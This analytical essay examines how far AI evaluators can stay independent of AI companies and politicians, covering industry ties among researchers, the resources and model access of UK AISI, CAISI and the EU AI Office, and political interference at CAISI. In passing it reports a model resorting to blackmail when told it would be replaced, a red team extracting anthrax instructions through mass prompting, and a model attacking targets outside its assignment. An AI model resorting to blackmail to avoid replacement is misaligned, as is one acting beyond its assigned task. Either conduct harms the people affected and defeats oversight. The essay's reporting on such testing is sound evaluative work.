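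The auditors in Gujarat fall between these extremes. Under the old system they passed 2.3 times as many factories as met the limit for particulates. These figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But it would make sense if money did more damage where checks were weaker. Medical regulators and journals scrutinize drug trials, while nobody had been repeating the Gujarat auditors' measurements. AI evaluation today gets little of the scrutiny that drug trials do.

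### Ties between AI researchers and companies

AI has no equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27. To calculate one, researchers would need many studies of the same question about the same models, some funded by companies and some not, and would need to know which were which. Research so far mostly documents that ties between experts and companies exist.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla started much of this work with "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), which compared how large technology companies fund universities and academic events with the methods of the tobacco industry. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call the similarities striking. The comparison shows that AI companies have the same opportunities as tobacco companies did and use some of the same methods, but it can't establish that they have the same aims or success. Historians know what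 tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced the release of their internal documents, and no comparable archive exists for AI.

The following year Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. The share with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. This is strong evidence of close ties between companies and influential research, but some of those papers were probably influential because companies had hired very good researchers.

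Readers often can't see experts' ties to AI companies. Casper and colleagues give the example of a 2024 paper on how governments should use evidence in AI policy. The paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had positions in for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Specialists would probably have recognised some of the names, but a legislative aide might not have.

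The most careful recent study covers social media research, where outside scientists also depend on companies for data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the journal's disclosure period, had been employed or funded by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had worked with those companies' employees. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified them from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

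Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any of these ties, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. But authors who had published at least six of these articles almost always had a tie. Of the academic editors who decided what to publish, 34% had one. A government that wanted advisers without conflicts of interest could find plenty of independent social media researchers, but it would have to pass over many of the famous ones.

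Some of these ties are weak. A scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as having a tie even if her new article is about Facebook, and past collaboration was the most common kind of tie. But the search also missed a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

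The finding most directly relevant to bias is that articles about how users share misinformation had more industry ties than average, while articles about the dynamics of the platforms themselves had few. This could be because companies prefer research that blames users rather than the product for the problems of social media, or because studies of users need more company data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that money redirected the research, but their result matches Shearer and Davies's worry about companies setting the agenda for AI research.

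*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) looks beyond research to company influence in general. The team searched news coverage of major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common involved shaping the public debate and avoiding or contesting existing laws. This is a useful catalogue of what companies try, but journalists report conflict more readily than quiet cooperation, and a count of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded.

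### How industry expertise reaches government

Companies can also influence a government without biasing any researcher, by affecting which experts officials hear from and which problems they discuss. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 academic capture and 9 information management. Seven thought officials deferred to the industry's status, which is a form of the cultural capture that Kwak described.

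With only 17 interviews, these numbers show which channels experts think of, not how much each one changes policy. Still, more of the experts worried about companies' influence on the agenda than about their influence on academics. If they are right, a public agency that produced excellent test results would leave much of the industry's influence in place unless it could also raise subjects that companies preferred to avoid. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in civil society as well as in government, and funding AI work with money from outside the industry.

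Congress's need for AI expertise gives companies access to policymakers. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Company-sponsored briefings fill some of the gap, and fellowships fill more of it. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's own organisation trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a programme that takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

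Critics complain that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. The complaint is about where the fellows come from and who pays for them, and doesn't establish that they give different advice. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the programmes are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

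Congress used to employ such people in its Office of Technology Assessment, which was founded in 1972 and produced some 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. At the end it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. In 2025 Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying, though not all of it on AI. A team at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has taken over part of the old office's role. The team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, and Kosar calls it "better than nothing".

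Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public. Wagner's fear of information capture was partly that firms would overwhelm officials with technical material at this stage. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with AI. They gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and compared businesses with other groups.

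Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group but backed them with less evidence than every group except individuals. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, of which 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

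Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, and they are right about volume. But a company can put facts in its comment that only it knows, with no source to cite, and officials can't check them. Few citations may therefore indicate an information advantage as easily as the lack of one. The study also doesn't measure what officials did with the comments, and earlier research it reviews found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules across government. Companies can also influence officials through lobbying and the hearings that Leach studied.

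### Employees who speak against their employers

Being paid by an AI company does not reliably make experts agree with it, since many critics of these companies have worked for them. Akcigit and colleagues begin their paper with Geoffrey Hinton, who sold a start-up to Google in 2013 and went to work there with two of his students. He left ten years later and has been warning about the dangers of AI ever since. However, he said he had left so that he could talk about those dangers without considering how this affected Google, so by his own account the job had been a constraint.

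Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 also supports both sides. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. His refusal shows that an expert can give up a great deal of money to be able to speak candidly. But OpenAI had been using money to discourage criticism, and people who signed and kept quiet would not have made the news.

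In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, which suggests that they don't feel they must leave public debate to their bosses. But signing a letter with hundreds of others is less risky than resigning alone. The letter would also be stronger evidence of independence if it asked for something the signatories' employers opposed, but in the same month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were themselves converging on regulation.

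The companies also publish findings that seem to hurt them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, when placed in a fictional company and told it would be replaced, usually resorted to blackmail. Most industries volunteer less about their products. The finding did Anthropic little harm, though, because it ran the same test on its competitors' models and many of them behaved just as badly. Critics such as LeCun would say that alarming results also help a company that wants stricter rules. Publishing something that could lose it customers or delay a release would be better evidence of a company's candour.

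In 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left in the dispute that followed. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her.

This evidence refutes the claim that experts say whatever the people paying them want. It limits but doesn't refute the claim that dependence biases what a field studies and publishes, because a biased field can still publish plenty of honest bad news. In the earlier example from medicine, about 36 out of 100 industry trials would still fail to find that the sponsor's drug worked. Those 36 wouldn't prove independence, because money may have changed the results of 14 others. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI. Officials can read the findings that companies publish and listen to employees who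 speak up, but they would have to see the companies' records to learn how many other findings there were.

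## Whether governments can hire AI experts and get access to models

A government that wants to see what companies leave out of their publications needs people who can test a frontier model and access to one. UK AISI, CAISI and the European Commission's AI Office have tried to secure both. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024 on the developers of general-purpose models. The British experience is the most encouraging because it shows that a government can hire capable testers and get them models before release, although companies can still refuse access.

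### What each body has to work with

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026) | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | Total staff less than a third of UK AISI's (mid-2026) | More than 140 staff of all kinds planned (May 2024) |
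| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 (September 2026) | Federal pay; the general scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 | EU institutions' pay scales |
| Powers over developers | None (May 2026) | None (mid-2026) | Can demand information and access, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines (from August 2026) |
| Access to models | Before release, if the developer agrees (September 2026) | Before release, if the developer agrees (mid-2026) | On demand, but release does not have to wait for a test (from August 2026) |

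The British budget and staff numbers come from the AI Security Institute's own website. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no period for the spending, so it is hard to say how much the yearly budget will rise.

Reports of CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the budget at the same level in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, for a total of about $15 million. The lower figure better reflects what CAISI can count on, since a two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

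The loan also explains most of the disagreement about how far CAISI's funding lags behind that of its British counterpart. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the funding, while an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), says CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as UK AISI. At the exchange rate in press reports from May 2026, UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.9 times its $10 million without it. The Associated Press evidently left out the loan, and its "one-eighth" slightly understates the resulting gap.

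### The dispute over $20 million or $100 million

Many members of Congress agree that CAISI needs more money, but they haven't settled on an amount. Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

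Obernolte called the sum in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. He and Trahan had put the same $100 million figure in their draft Great American AI Act earlier that month, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

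Transformer's two sources give a different account. They say that a House rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because a bill may not authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Roll Call and FedScoop both report that Obernolte did offer the amendment, so Transformer's sources are probably wrong about that detail. But the ceiling would explain why he gave up on a change that the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat both seemed to want. Babin said he supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

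UK AISI spends at most about $890,000 a year for each technical employee, including support staff and research grants. At that rate, $20 million would pay for roughly 22 technical staff, and $100 million for a little over 110. The smaller team could test a few models a year for a few dangers, but it could not also put evaluators inside every frontier developer, as the SAFE draft would require, or license and re-check private verifiers. Even $100 million would only be permission to spend, because Congress has to appropriate the money separately.

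The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap and then withdrew that amendment too. If the cap stayed low, CAISI could spend a bigger budget on computing power and contractors but would gain little additional in-house expertise.

The White House does not publicly oppose more resources for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that testers are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

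### How a test works by agreement

Neither Britain nor the United States requires developers to submit models for testing before release, but developers can agree to it voluntarily.

1. The evaluator asks for access, or the developer offers it. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, so the evaluator relies on the developer to mention it.
2. The two sides settle what the evaluator will get, and in particular whether this includes a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.
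3. The testers work in the time between getting the model and its release. The developer controls both dates.
4. The evaluator shows the developer what it has found. The developer tries to fix the problems and reports back. To check the repairs before release, the testers need the developer to give them the repaired version.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model. It can ignore the findings.
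6. The evaluator decides what to publish, within whatever limits it has agreed with the developer.

The evaluator depends on the company at every step, and skill only partly makes up for this. UK AISI's "red team" of mock attackers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A good team can therefore learn something useful even if the developer hands over the model late. But a few days may not be enough to find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which is one of the questions the institute studies.

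Accounts also differ on how much the companies tell UK AISI. The New York Times says the institute's researchers get no information about how developers train and create their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the training data and code. Without the training data, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model has learned a skill or memorised the test.

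The companies have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people with links to the intelligence services, who may know things about weapons and hacking that no company knows. They may also hope that cooperation will make a law seem unnecessary. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public over fears about hacking, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The arrangement served both sides well, but Anthropic decided who got access.

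Governments have so far preferred to request access to AI models rather than require it. In June 2026 the White House asked for early access in an executive order. In December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out the British prime minister's request that companies be transparent and work with UK AISI on new standards, and offered them independent evaluation. A year earlier, a member of the House of Lords had asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The government replied in *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025) that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

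The EU can legally require developers to give it access to their models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of learning that it will, so the AI Office shouldn't have to rely on goodwill to learn about powerful models. The Office can demand documents, and if these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

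These powers would remove much of the dependence in steps 1, 2 and 5, but they apply only from August 2026, and the Act does not require companies to wait for a test before releasing a model. The Office could therefore have a legal right to better access than UK AISI has, but still see a model later than UK AISI does.

### What the tests have found

UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. In one session the newspaper observed, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax. The testers then used their own software to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

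This is evidence about safeguards more than about the danger to the public, because few people have the institute's tools and it is unclear from the report whether the recipe would have worked. But safeguards still have to withstand skilled attackers, because a successful method can spread to people with much less skill.

The institute also measures what models can do. In the spring of 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually take 20 hours.

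In other tests, the testers watched for harmful actions that nobody had requested. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in a full simulation, through the software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on how the testers built the simulation, so they don't show how likely a customer's agent is to do the same, and the rise between the two models is more informative.

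OpenAI reported the same kind of behaviour before UK AISI did, disclosing in July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. UK AISI added a rate and a comparison. Repeated tests are needed to show that the problem is getting worse, because a company disclosure after an accident can establish only that it happened.

Developers do publish some of the institute's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This suggests that outside testers catch things the companies' own staff miss. The lists are weaker evidence against CAISI, because it may have reported its findings privately and it stopped publishing its assessments in June. Companies also choose what goes into these documents, so the lists can't show how many findings the companies left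 out.

Anyone can test open-weight models without a company's permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If every company stopped cooperating, the institute could still get a rough idea of what closed models had been able to do half a year earlier. That would help with planning defences, but it would come too late to influence a release.

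Good findings can reach the top of a government even when the evaluator has no powers. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a warning from the institute's directors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had told him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, but his requests to the companies remained voluntary.

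### Why experts come, and how long they stay

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at top American universities. Only 31% said they would consider a government job, compared with 68% for a large company and 75% for academia. The survey dates from 2020, before the boom in AI pay, so the figure may be different now.

Between 64% and 70% of the graduates said that each of four things was extremely important to them: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research. They rated government below both academia and the private sector on all four. Salary mattered too, especially to graduates from abroad, but raising pay alone would not address most of these complaints.

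UK AISI has tried to address both pay and working conditions. In its recruiting material, it promises access to models before release, ample computing power, early responsibility and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". But some of its work is secret, which makes the jobs less attractive because researchers may not be able to publish their best results.

The AI Security Institute gets around the civil service pay scale by adding a "technical allowance" for scarce skills to the base salary. *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advertisement for researchers, lists pay of £145,000 for the most senior recruit, of which £74,605 is base salary and the rest is the allowance. The state also pays 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, into a pension. This is generous for a British civil servant but far less than the seven-figure packages that some recruits turned down.

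Nationality rules also help Britain hire. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while US federal jobs mostly go to citizens. But some of the institute's work requires security clearance, and the highest level usually takes ten years of residence in the UK.

Enough people have accepted these terms that the institute has more than 100 technical staff. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, studied at Harvard and then chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. The people serving as its chief scientist and research director in June 2026 had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI has also recruited well, despite its budget. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment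 (making models behave as their developers intend).

A government needs to attract only a hundred or so unusual AI experts, not the typical one. In Stanford HAI's survey of North America, only nine of 2024's new AI PhDs went into government, so the United States would struggle to fill a large agency with them. But UK AISI suggests that a small, well-funded group with interesting work can recruit from the companies it tests.

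Keeping those people is harder. Some UK AISI staff describe their jobs as a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase for what he wants at CAISI. An institute with 100 technical staff has to replace 50 of them every year if they stay for two years on average, or 25 if they stay for four. It also loses what each departing employee knew about how a particular developer behaved in earlier tests.

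By November 2026, UK AISI's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director in May, and de Zoete and Burnikell were its directors by the end of November. Several people left CAISI during 2026, and the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival.

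Some people who leave government go to work for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the body that became CAISI, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The BBC reported in October 2025 that Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, had become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He held those roles when he later told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Testers still in government can see from these moves that a good relationship with a developer may benefit them later, though neither move shows that Kelly or Sunak favoured Anthropic while in office.

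### What to do about people with ties

A public evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer would lose many of the people who know how these models work, including Christiano and Leung. But people hired from developers bring their friendships and habits of thought with them, and possibly shares in their former employers. Each way of reducing this problem deals with a different kind of tie.

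Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to deal with. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became the first chair of UK AISI's predecessor in June 2023, owned part of Anthropic. Under an agreement published in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold that stake and his holdings in two other companies within the institute's scope. The price was based on the shares' value on the date he took the job, so he gained nothing from changes in their value while he was in office. He also arranged to receive no personal profit from a fourth company, Stability AI.

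This was expensive for him. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 reports suggested that it might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring dilution by later investors, a stake worth £100,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth £22.5 million. Hogarth was already a successful investor, but an engineer whose wealth is mostly in her employer's shares might well decline to join on those terms.

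Hogarth remained a partner in Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of the firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope and not to pass on confidential information. Such recusal works reasonably well for a chair with a few identifiable investments, but it would be much harder to apply to testers because there are only about five frontier developers. Barring the scientific leaders of June 2026 from judging their former employers would have kept at least one of them away from OpenAI's models and at least one away from Google's. The institute's technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the same rule would keep some of them away from almost any leading model.

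Neither rule addresses what is probably the most important conflict of interest, the hope of a future job at a tested company, which an official can still have after selling her shares. A ban on joining any tested company for, say, a year after leaving would help, but UK AISI would have to pay people for that year or accept fewer recruits. Mixing staff from rival companies, universities and the intelligence services may be a cheaper protection, because a former OpenAI employee who went easy on OpenAI would have to do so in front of colleagues who have no loyalty to the company.

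The institute's record is somewhat reassuring, because staff who came from the leading companies have found serious flaws in those companies' products. But most of these findings help the developer, which can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. A recommendation to delay a profitable release would be a harder test of the staff's independence. The institute gives much of its advice in private, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether it has made one.

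Governments can become dependent on the companies even if no official has ties to them. The Treasury's October package included £100 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats with AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A government that accepts up to twice its own contribution from two developers may hesitate to offend either of them, even though the laboratory is separate from UK AISI and is not responsible for testing those companies.

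### The EU's outside experts

The EU has tried to get independent expertise without making all of its experts civil servants. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Under rules the Commission adopted in March 2025, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members can keep their jobs at universities and research institutes, so the EU does not have to match company salaries or persuade academics to leave their posts.

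Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must each publish a declaration of interests. This is stricter than the British approach, which lets former company staff test models and manages their conflicts of interest afterwards.

The panel has the unusual power to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, and this can lead the Office to evaluate the model. The Office can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation, and they have to meet the same standard of independence. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

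However, a strict standard of independence excludes much of the field, because many AI researchers work in industry or depend on it. The remaining experts are the least likely to have worked with an unreleased frontier model, so they may not know which internal documents to request. They do the work part-time, and they can only issue an alert if they suspect a danger before they have seen most of the evidence.

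The panel is therefore better suited to checking full-time testers than to replacing them. Its members could examine whether the testers asked hard enough questions and whether their conclusions followed from the results, which takes scientific judgement more than recent experience inside a company. They could also notice if staff hired from the companies kept giving those companies the benefit of the doubt. UK AISI has outside scientists such as Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board, but they lack a comparable statutory power to trigger an investigation.

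## Whether an agency can be independent of politicians

Protecting testers from AI companies does not protect them from the government that employs them. An agency can have its own experts, a good budget and access to every frontier model, and still take orders from a president who wants to help one developer and punish another. Companies can also influence the agency indirectly, by advising the politicians who control it.

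A government with favourites can distort findings in both directions. If officials make the skilled tester from the earlier table drop half of its warnings about a favoured company, a pass for that company lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 6.4% instead of 2.3%. If they make it turn one in five passes for a company they dislike into warnings, a warning about that company raises the chance to 28% instead of 64%, because most of the extra warnings concern harmless models. The tester is as skilled as before, but readers cannot interpret its results without knowing how each company stands with the government.

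### What happened at CAISI in 2026

No statute sets out CAISI's job, so the administration could change the center's leadership and work in 2026 without asking Congress.

In April the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he became director of CAISI. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. His removal is well established, but the motive rests on press reports. Officials had a legitimate reason for concern, since Burns would have been judging his former employer's models. But recusal could have addressed that, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had come from OpenAI and was still in his post in July.

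In May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website. Transformer says the department gave no explanation. The change was publicly visible, but the claim that the White House ordered it comes from unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models after the change.

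CAISI stopped publishing the results of its assessments in June. The Hindustan Times' sources say that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to hold them back while the government carried out a new executive order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross, but her quoted statement did not address the halt. The halt itself is not in doubt, since members of Congress began asking about it in August and CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

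According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a voluntary scheme for developers, in which the National Security Agency checks new models against a secret benchmark. Some secrecy is justified, because the details of a hacking test can help hackers. But UK AISI published its findings on Mythos within six days of the model's announcement, so a tester can evidently inform the public without revealing those details.

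CAISI also had little influence over the government's biggest decisions about AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI's independence from industry did little for the public if business leaders influenced the decision more than the government's testers did.

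Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed this to MeriTalk, which makes it the best documented of the changes. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director.

The White House then created a new body above the center. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and CAISI became CAISSI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that the force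 answers to Trump and his chief of staff and must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress designed to be independent of the president.

Reports soon followed that the White House was taking more direct control of CAISI's staff. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity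 to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement was, and both rely on unnamed sources, but they agree closely enough that some shift towards the White House is likely.

Later in November the White House replaced Cairncross. Trump thought he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If the October report was right, CAISI's senior staff lost one of their two new supervisors within weeks of being assigned to him.

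### The case for being close to the president

Some people think the new arrangement could help CAISI because closeness to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. This is plausible, because CAISI's biggest weakness before October was that nobody had to listen to it. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does, according to Transformer. A tester who could speak directly to the president's staff might have had more influence in the dispute over Mythos. There was little sign of extra money by November, though, when the Associated Press still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

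The critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter left to the president's discretion. He thinks this approach overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

If CAISI can both advise the president and publish, its closeness to him does the public fairly little harm, because outsiders can compare the government's decisions with the evidence. Since June it has only been able to advise. On 3 December officials from the president's AI task force met the six companies that had signed his accord, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The White House's statement repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate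 and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The assessment may well be right, but CAISI no longer publishes anything that would help outsiders check it.

### The end of for-cause protection for most commissions

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to limit this kind of interference was to put an agency under a commission of several members and give them for-cause removal protection, so the president could not fire them at will.

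The Supreme Court upheld limits on the president's power to fire FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt had fired one over policy differences. Nine years earlier, the Court had struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could fire a postmaster. It reconciled the two decisions by classing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", unlike the executive work of a postmaster. Courts later upheld similar limits for many other boards.

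On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that arrangement. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, despite the statute. Six justices held that the statute's limit on his power to remove her was unconstitutional, and they overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's argument:

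1. The Constitution vests "the executive power" in one person, the president.
2. Anyone else who exercises part of that power does so on the president's behalf.
3. The president can control such people only if he can fire them at will.
4. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in federal court, and all of these are executive acts.
5. Congress therefore cannot protect its commissioners from removal.

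The majority also relied on history, especially the First Congress's debate in 1789 over the first three executive departments. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials and that the early record was far more divided than the majority acknowledged. She pointed out that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and predicted "chaos" as courts worked out how far the new rule went. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, accepted that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known presidents would control them. He also thought Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back.

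The Court did not apply the rule to the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it kept Lisa Cook on the bank's board of governors after Trump had tried to fire her. Accounts of the ruling differ. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) takes a similar view. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) calls the decision narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case.

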